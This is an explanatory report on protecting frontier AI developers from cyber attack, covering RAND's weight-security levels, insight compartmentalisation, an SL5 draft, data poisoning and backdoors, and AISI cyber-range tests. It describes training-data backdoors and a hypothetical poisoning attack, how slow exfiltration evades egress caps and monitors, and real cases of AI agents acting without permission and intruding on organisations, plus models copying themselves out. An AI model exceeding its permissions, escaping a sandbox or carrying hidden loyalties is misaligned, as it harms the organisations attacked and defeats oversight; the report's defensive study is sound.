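# Protecting frontier AI development from cyber attack with AI-based monitoring and defence

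## What must be protected, and how AI can help defend it

AI-based cyber defence uses machine learning and language models to find weaknesses in computer systems, spot break-ins and limit the damage. It is particularly important for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Besides the source code, passwords and customer records that any technology company holds, they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Governments that use these models depend on the developers to prevent theft and to deliver models that nobody has secretly altered.

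Attackers can now use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, to try thousands of routes into a network faster than any human team can. In response, security teams have begun to give some of their own work to AI.

### The development pipeline

The development pipeline is the chain of data, software, computing clusters, tests, storage and services that developers use to build and deliver a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that logs and user ratings from the finished service are used in the next round of training, so an intruder at the end of the pipeline may also influence its beginning.

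**Data collection and processing.** A developer gathers text, images and code, filters out what it does not want, removes duplicates and pays people to label some of the rest. Much of the raw material comes from public sources or commercial sellers, as the research organisation RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights*, so stealing it often gains an attacker little. An attacker can gain more by altering the data. Text planted in a training set can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. An attacker can also target the processing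 software, where changing a single routing rule can shift the composition of a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code.

**Third-party software.** Every later stage runs on code that other people wrote. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects of the sort that AI companies use in production. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The projects are a reference collection, not any one developer's inventory. Nobody reads that much code, which is why attackers like supply-chain attacks, in which they reach a target by compromising software, data, hardware or a service that the target relies on. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many model providers. The release copied cloud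 credentials and access keys from its users' machines. Credentials are an asset at every stage of the pipeline because a stolen key gives an attacker the same access as its owner, and the login looks legitimate.

**Training clusters** are where thousands of processors turn data into weights and researchers test their ideas. The asset most specific to this stage is algorithmic insights, the term *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The paper cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights are hard to protect because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through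 an overheard phone call.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen insight, such as a training method, produces nothing until someone with enough processors, data and engineers applies it. That person can then use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model, though a thief without those resources may only be able to sell them.

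An intruder in the cluster could also tamper with the model's integrity, meaning its freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Both are difficult to check for. Engineers can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the result with the released file, but rerunning training does not reproduce a model's weights bit for bit. A matching digital fingerprint shows that a weight file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, but it does not show whether the stated training procedure produced the file.

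**Test environments.** Before release, staff test unfinished models in sandboxes, which are computer systems isolated from the internet and the rest of the network. A thief who gets in may reach a model that is stronger than anything on sale and whose safeguards are incomplete. Sandboxes must also keep the model from getting out. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on unreleased models, warns that poor security could let a company's own model become an insider threat, for instance by trying to copy itself out.

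**Weight storage.** RAND focused on weights because they are the product of all the earlier stages of development. In its 2024 figures, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders because it slows exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of the victim's systems. Two terabytes take almost two days to move over a link capped at 100 megabits a second. Such caps are one form of egress control, the set of limits on what may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. Size does not protect the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

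**Services for customers and governments.** Developers cannot take the weights offline, because paying users expect answers around the clock. The software that serves those answers is often new and hastily run. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a study of ways to test such systems, lists what an attacker can get from a model server without a login: free use of expensive processors, a chance to steal or poison models and, with some workflow tools, the ability to run any code on the host. An exposed configuration file can reveal the keys to an organisation's accounts with model providers. Integrity matters most for these services, because one upstream compromise can reach many deployments that share a model, a library or an update channel, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure. A hostile state could also gain more from subverting a model inside a ministry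 than from stealing one.

### The attackers

Criminals want what they can use or sell, such as computing time, account keys and customer records. Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders must gain. The specialists RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. That risk includes people who mean no harm, such as a researcher who explains too much at a conference. States can also create insiders by bribing or extorting employees, or by placing candidates in job interviews.

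States also have patience and reusable tools. A state that found an unknown browser flaw for an earlier operation can use it again at little extra cost, so an outsider who counts the full cost of finding the flaw may overestimate the cost of the attack. According to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice the previous year's number, and most came from hostile states. That count covers the whole country, so it shows that states are active but not how often they target AI companies. RAND grades protection for model weights by the attackers it is meant to stop, from amateurs at security level SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5.

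AI agents complicate this list. Usually an agent is a tool that helps a criminal or a state work faster. The NCSC believes AI already helps attackers cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But a developer's own model can also become the intruder during a test, without anyone directing it to attack. According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents of their own. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word deflects blame from the companies.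 His objection also has a practical basis, since an agent under test starts inside the developer's systems with whatever permissions the staff gave it.

### From telemetry to response

Ordinary security monitoring starts with telemetry, the records that machines, networks and accounts produce of events such as logins, file reads, new programs and connections to outside addresses. A security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, exports these records from live systems to a separate platform, which runs detection rules over them. A rule might flag any storage server that sends more than 50 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address within an hour. When the rule matches, the platform raises an alert. An analyst then does alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, how severe it is and who must act. The alert may be false, for example because an engineer was moving a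 backup. If it is real, someone cuts the connection, locks the account and works out what the intruder took.

Even a low false positive rate, the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags, can produce many false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's systems record ten million events a day and the rules wrongly flag one harmless event in ten thousand, or about a thousand a day. If five events belong to a real attack and the rules catch all five, precision, the share of flagged events that are real attacks, is about half of one per cent. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all would take about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The team could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold to 500 gigabytes, but a patient thief would then avoid triggering the rule by sending 40 gigabytes at a time.

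An alert that waits six hours in a queue may still help against a human intruder who works over several weeks, but it would help far less against an AI agent that finishes in an afternoon. In August 2026, after developers disclosed that models had acted without permission during tests, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

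### Three jobs for AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the NCSC have published a joint account of what AI can do for defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises it as system hardening, better threat detection and investigation, and automated mitigation and response. There is a good case for grouping investigation with response instead of detection, because it begins once someone has accepted an alert as real, and responders use its findings to decide which machines and accounts to cut off.

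Hardening means finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. A model reads source code or cloud settings, identifies a possible flaw, tests whether an attacker could exploit it and, in early demonstrations, writes the fix. AISI tried a version of this on its own research cloud and found misconfigurations. The methods that engineers put more effort into gave more conclusive results. In the pilot behind the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, departments ran frontier-model agents over public government code, and the agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could validate them.

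AI can address the arithmetic above by helping with detection and triage. A statistical model can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, whereas a rule only applies a fixed threshold. A language model can take an alert, pull the related records from several logs, check whether they are consistent and write a summary for the analyst. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of unofficial notes on the joint account, raises the hope that such tools will catch slow intrusions that stay below every threshold, and the concern that analysts will rely too heavily on assessments they cannot inspect. All of this depends on machines logging the relevant activity, such as logins.

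In investigation, an AI system uses scattered records to work out which account the attacker used first, where they went next and what left the network. Response then uses those findings to block traffic, isolate a program or revoke access. Response is the riskiest of the three jobs because a wrong response can do more damage than the attack. For example, locking the account that runs a training cluster could stop weeks of work over a false alarm. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC therefore advises defenders to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which often consist of advising a person.

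### Watching machines and watching agents

"AI-based monitoring" refers to two very different activities. One uses AI to search telemetry from machines, networks and accounts for signs of an intruder. The other uses AI to monitor an AI agent's commands, tool calls and, in chain-of-thought monitoring, written reasoning. IAPS makes a similar distinction between infrastructure security and "AI control", which involves trying to block harmful behaviour as it happens, on the assumption that a model may be compromised.

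Monitoring network logs and monitoring AI agents' reasoning can each miss what the other catches. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password leaves no trace in any agent's reasoning. An agent that uses its own valid credentials to read files it shouldn't may look like routine traffic in the network logs, while its written reasoning reveals the plan. A developer can monitor reasoning only in agents whose records it holds, which includes its own models but not an attacker's. Good results from one method are therefore weak evidence about how well the other works.

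### What each kind of evidence can show

Expert threat analyses can include attacks that never became public. Many of the national security specialists who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. But these analyses rely on judgement rather than measurement, and RAND's experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones.

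Measurements of how well AI can attack and defend come from controlled tests in artificial settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. On defence, the UK Government similarly notes that a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to real flaws being found and fixed.

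Incident reports describe attacks on real organisations, but only those that noticed an attack and disclosed it, so the reports prove that something can happen but give little evidence of how often. A single intrusion with a full record, like the one at Hugging Face, is only one case, but it shows the order of events and the points where a defender could have stepped in. Developers' and governments' accounts of their own defences show what a team can operate from day to day, though these accounts usually come from the people who built the defences. Figures on cost and adoption help show whether other organisations can afford the same tools and have the staff to act on what the tools find.

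## What expert threat analyses say

States do not publish how they steal secrets, so outsiders learn about the strongest attackers mostly by asking people who have defended against them. RAND studied the theft of model weights this way in 2024, and its five security levels have become a common reference point. RAND researchers have extended the method to algorithmic insights, and a group of security engineers has drafted a standard for the top level, SL5. RAND did not cover tampering, which IAPS has analysed separately.

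### How RAND built its levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier developers, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were security specialists in government national security roles, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats.

The team first sorted cyber operations into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. The classes run from amateur attempts to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Because the classes describe operations rather than organisations, an intelligence agency's routine work can fall into the fourth class and its work can fall into the fifth when it commits all its resources to a single target.

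RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords, tricking staff or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others are physical or human, including bribery, an armed break-in and a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts attested to cases that had never become public. The last rule allows RAND to include secret methods, though readers cannot check them.

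The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represents the chance that a single operation could successfully use the vector against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. A high score therefore doesn't mean the attack would probably work against a well-defended developer. The team showed its draft scores to the experts, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are rough, rounded averages that also account for non-numerical comments.

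Finally, the team matched defences to attackers. Each security level should stop the corresponding class of attacker, so SL3 should stop the third class. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector, meaning they could feasibly use it. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two state-level classes. A company that prepares only for criminals and insiders could reasonably ignore those eight, but would be vulnerable to a state that used them.

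### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative: a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions in RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with a second factor, minimal permissions, encrypted weights, software updates within two weeks to a month |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, physical security keys, outside penetration tests, a response team on call day and night |
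| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores for weights, interfaces that stop even authorised users from copying them, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
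| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or inside specialised tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that the security team expects to hold even if every other layer fails. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in 2024.

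The type of monitoring changes as the security level rises. At SL1, the developer logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it also records every use of code that can reach the weights, in a log that can be added to but not edited. It also either blocks stray copies of the weights or regularly searches the network for them. These measures mainly help a team reconstruct a theft afterwards.

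At SL3, RAND adds continuous monitoring. Staff read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and software checks for anomalies, such as a jump in data volume, an unusually long connection or a large amount of model output that is not readable text. The software must add up activity across all of a user's sessions, and across all users in a given period, to catch a thief who works slowly or uses many fake accounts. Developers also compare their running software with a trusted reference copy. They may use honeypots, decoys such as a fake weights file that no employee has a reason to open, though many experts thought these ineffective.

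SL4 requires the developer to recognise every communication with the weight store as one of a small number of known uses, rather than look for suspicious traffic. Anything else raises an alert until someone explains it. This would produce constant false alarms on an ordinary company network, and RAND accepts that a developer may have to reserve it for its most important systems. It is practical around the weights because SL4 also removes most software and connections there. Hardware protects the logs from editing, and any change to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see it. To test the isolation, the developer also runs software in the weight store that continually tries to copy itself out.

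RAND's overview of SL5 adds no monitoring measures; the extra protection comes from isolation, guards and hardware. AI-based monitoring therefore has most to offer at SL3 and SL4, where there is still traffic to analyse and anomaly detection is explicitly required. RAND was more cautious about defences built into or around the model, such as a second model that screens its inputs for attacks. It considered these less reliable than most of the measures it listed because the field was so young.

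The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels, as some thought SL3 would stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 limits depend on the kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with capped output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

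### How much time an egress cap buys

If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief copying them at 1 gigabyte a second would have the whole file in about 33 minutes. Capping the transfer rate at 1 megabyte a second would lengthen the theft to about 23 days. If nobody read the alert for six hours, the thief would have about 1 per cent of the file under the cap, but would have finished more than five hours earlier without it.

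The real margin is smaller because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits. If the original uses 16, a thief could shrink the weights inside the developer's network and send 500 gigabytes, which takes about six days under the same cap. Many models also consist of specialised parts, some of which may be worth stealing on their own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file. For the two-terabyte model, that means 200 gigabytes, which would take a little over two days to send instead of 23.

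RAND's own caps are far tighter. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a hardware limit covers every connection, for instance a cable that cannot carry more. RAND suggests 5 per cent a year but notes that the right threshold needs more research. For two terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. Stealing even the 200-gigabyte portion would take two years.

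The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not hinder legitimate work, while others said they would fail and severely harm normal use. At about four bytes of text per token, a cap of 3 kilobytes a second allows roughly 800 tokens a second. That is plenty for researchers who need only short results, but it would serve just 16 customers at a time if each received 50 tokens a second. A developer could spread its customers over many installations, each with its own cap, but an intruder who reached several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

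### Why insights are harder to fence in

A bandwidth cap does not protect an insight that fits in one message. A two-kilobyte description of a training method passes through the 1-megabyte-per-second cap in 0.002 seconds, and through the SL4 cap in less than a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took up this problem in July 2026, using the same approach as RAND's earlier study. They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. The new levels build on the ones for weights, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A developer could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights. The framework describes what it would probably take to protect an insight from a given attacker, and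 leaves the developer to decide which insights are worth protecting.

Developers can keep weights in a few places behind a narrow interface, since most people who use a model never need to read the file. But researchers need to read, discuss and change one another's methods, so copies spread through files, chats and memories. Some leaks, such as a conversation over dinner, leave no telemetry. The participants in the study rated threats that work through people, along with weaknesses in staffing and internal procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. A developer therefore cannot assume that only a state could obtain its methods this way.

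Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people and systems hold a complete insight. The two lowest levels are largely ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, separate network segments and checks on suppliers. At levels 4 and 5, staff work in isolated, shielded facilities, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on travel, remote work and communication. These restrictions affect daily research, so security is likely to conflict with productivity more than it does when protecting model weights.

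Compartmentalising information by project would also make AI-based monitoring more useful. When every researcher may open every document, a spy's reading is hard to distinguish from curiosity. With access limited by project, a detector could flag an engineer who repeatedly tries to open another team's training code. It would still miss anything the engineer shares in conversation.

### Planning for SL5

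In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the work developers would have to start early to get there. It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

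Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack by a state operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main customer would be a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Choosing this customer avoids a difficulty that RAND faced, the need to keep a frontier model online for paying users. The group expects a model that can do research to provide more of its value inside the company, where it can run on a network with no outside connection.

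The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families. Most come from a large catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the draft adds what SL5 would require beyond that catalogue. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because a company cannot add these at short notice, and leaves many ordinary measures for later versions.

The template for facilities is the kind of room where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, are shielded against radio signals, and have entrances with two interlocking doors. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times.

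Hardware is a harder problem, because developers depend on chipmakers. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips do not meet this standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, relies on a separate processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. A processor would also have to prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data. Developers need to raise these requirements with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

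The draft defines five sensitivity levels for staff, with increasingly thorough checks and monitoring. It acknowledges that private vetting is limited because companies lack access to government records and legal powers. It is still unclear whether SL5 is possible without government help.

Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the last line of defence, because it still works when monitoring misses an attack, but they don't specify the threshold. The method depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since large amounts of data would have to be carried between enclaves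 on encrypted drives.

The same limit affects chain-of-thought monitoring. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. A developer that wanted a second model to check that reasoning would have to run that second model inside the enclave, under the same strict rules on code. The draft counts a misbehaving model as an insider threat, but it contains no measures specifically for that case and relies on the overlap with defences against states.

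### Altered data and hidden behaviour

All these measures mainly protect secrets, but an attacker who wants to alter a model may not need to steal any. IAPS expects such attackers mainly to poison training data, partly because experiments have succeeded with only a few hundred malicious documents.

Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because a sabotaged model does worse on standard tests. IAPS also thinks sabotage is unlikely for now, because states have historically sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, and AI is not yet central enough to either. IAPS is more concerned about subversion, which it divides into three forms. A model might have a systematic political bias, which ordinary evaluations can often find. It might have a backdoor, which attackers can already build. Or it might have a "secret loyalty", working towards the attacker's goals in many situations without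 any trigger. IAPS judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for a secret loyalty but might acquire them soon.

IAPS describes a hypothetical attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at a leading AI company and study how the company filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with text they know will pass the filter. A coding model trained on this text inserts subtle security flaws, but only when a project looks American, and rarely enough that the flaws resemble ordinary mistakes. The company takes nine months to find out, and by then nobody can tell which of the software written in the meantime is safe.

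The officers in this story steal only knowledge of a filter, not weights, and an egress cap would not have stopped such a small theft. They could also make the backdoor harder to find by requiring two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company. A developer's tests might include American code but never that company's name.

IAPS proposes four kinds of defence: securing the infrastructure, checking the data and its origins, examining the finished model, and monitoring the model in use to block harmful actions. It considers all four significantly underdeveloped. Thiergart and colleagues give a more concrete procedure for data. The developer keeps all outside data in a separate staging area while automated detectors scan it for malicious content, and people review what the detectors flag. The developer also records which version of a detector checked which data,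 so that it can repeat the check when detectors improve. This last step is sensible because, as they admit, the best available detectors cannot stop sophisticated attackers. Poisoned data that a detector misses would enter the training set without human review.

The case for taking subversion seriously rests on experiments, the DeepSeek incident and reasoning about what states would want. Defenders can use IAPS's scenario to find weak points in their defences, but not to estimate how likely such an attack is.

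### Where developers are thought to stand

There is little expert opinion on developers' current security. In 2024, many of RAND's interviewees believed that many organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the listed measures in place, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for insights. They wrote that developers could probably begin level 3 now, which suggests that they did not assume it was already in place. IAPS says RAND's recommendations have not been fully implemented.

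Developers' published safety frameworks are voluntary policies in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both released one in 2023. RAND found that such frameworks often specified which attackers a model should withstand but did not contain concrete plans for security measures. RAND made that criticism two years ago, about early versions of the frameworks.

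There is less doubt about SL5, the top of the scale. A task force that hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 plainly does not think that anyone has it today. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing, but state in the draft that the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement. It shows that the companies take an interest in SL5, but it does not show that they comply with it.

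These are impressions of an industry, drawn from interviews and professional experience rather than audits, and they do not place any particular company at a particular level. Developers may have a legitimate reason to be slow to release better information, because RAND's advice for SL4 is to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive.

### How far to trust the judgements

RAND strengthened its analysis by asking the experts the same precisely defined question, discarding opinions that known cases contradicted, and reporting disagreements. But it did not measure how often attacks succeed against real developers, or whether companies at SL3 suffer fewer thefts than those at SL2.

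The estimates are also least reliable for the attacks that matter most to frontier developers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, the recruitment of insiders and the ability of states to stockpile zero-days (software flaws not yet known to the maker). Averaging hides such disagreement. If half the experts score a vector 1 and half score it 5, the average is 3, a score none of them gave. Showing the experts draft scores may also have pulled their answers towards the draft, and 14 of the 32 worked for the companies that would have to pay for the measures.

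RAND suspects that its scores are too low, because capable attackers probably use methods that outside experts have never seen. The scores could also be too high, because each one reflects the most capable attacker in a class, and some of the evidence for advanced methods is testimony that nobody outside government can examine. On balance, RAND's suspicion seems reasonable, since RAND cites several state operations that went undiscovered for years.

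AI attackers create a different problem, because the scores describe what was feasible for a single operation in 2024. If one attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, for example, twenty independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A human team may not have time for twenty attempts, but a group of AI agents might. The chance would be lower if the agents kept making the same mistake or if early failures alerted the defenders. The second possibility is a good reason to invest in detecting failed attempts.

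Agents could also change which class of attacker can use a vector. RAND requires four independent layers at SL4 because it expects state groups to have large numbers of zero-days. If AI tools gave a criminal syndicate a similar supply, RAND's rule would require four layers against that vector at SL3 too, where it currently requires only two. The shift would be uneven because AI can replace skilled labour in finding software flaws or writing convincing messages, but helps much less with planning an armed break-in or placing a spy on the staff.

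Deadlines for installing updates may need to change as well. At SL3 a developer has up to seven days to install critical updates on its production systems, and at SL2 it has 21. Those periods made sense when attackers also needed time to work out from an update how to exploit the flaw it fixed. An agent that could do so in a day would have up to six days to attack a developer that had followed the SL3 rules.

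## Controlled tests of attacks

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI agents attack them to test what the agents can do. This replaces some expert guesswork with measurement, though each result holds only for the network and rules AISI chose. Separate experiments have studied poisoned training data and models that attack software suppliers without being told to.

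### A 32-step attack on an unguarded network

The Last Ones, a range that AISI has used on many models, imitates a corporate network. The agent must extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The agent starts with access to the network and a set of standard security tools. It must then map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar software functions. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

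AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

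Each version had only ten attempts, so the gap between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. A second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never did.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalise an agent for actions that would normally trigger alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

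Even a small chance of being caught at each step could substantially lower an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent finishes 60 per cent of its attempts when nobody is watching, and each of the 32 steps carries a 5 per cent chance of an alert that leads someone to remove the agent. It would get through all the steps unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time, so its success rate would fall to about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per step, the success rate would be about 43 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance for this range, and an agent might behave more quietly if alerts had consequences.

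AISI also uses shorter tasks that each test a narrow skill, and rates them by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI could not say by how much without harder tests, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

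### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, in December 2026. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, which makes it more relevant to a frontier developer than The Last Ones. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that protects individual computers. Its designers deliberately left no route to the goal, administrative control of the research section, whereas The Last Ones contains a series of weaknesses placed for the agent to find.

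| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

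All three models tested on Zero Energy come from OpenAI. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one further attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

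Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median attack cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of networks even if many attempts failed.

The models' runs were long, however, with a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If an alert fired in the first hour of a 15.4-hour run and waited six hours for an analyst, the defenders would still have about eight hours to stop the attack. The range could not test whether they would succeed. It ran automated protection on its computers but had no security operations centre and no human or AI incident response, so Zero Energy tests only how well a network resists attack on its own.

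Several other conditions helped the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest updates. Most importantly, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models direct access to internal systems, which AISI had not intended. AISI described this as a starting position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. This access cannot have been enough on its own, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But the results are little evidence of whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

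The network was also small and had no old systems, cloud services or real users, so it is hard to say whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, far sooner than the seven days that RAND's SL3 allows for critical updates.

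Tests on individual pieces of software also depend heavily on which defences are switched on. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, describes how the model found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript and wrote a working exploit. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. With ordinary settings, this flaw alone would not have given the model full control of the browser. However, Irregular tested the model on software that people use, whereas a range tests an agent on a network that the testers built.

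### Attacks that nobody requested

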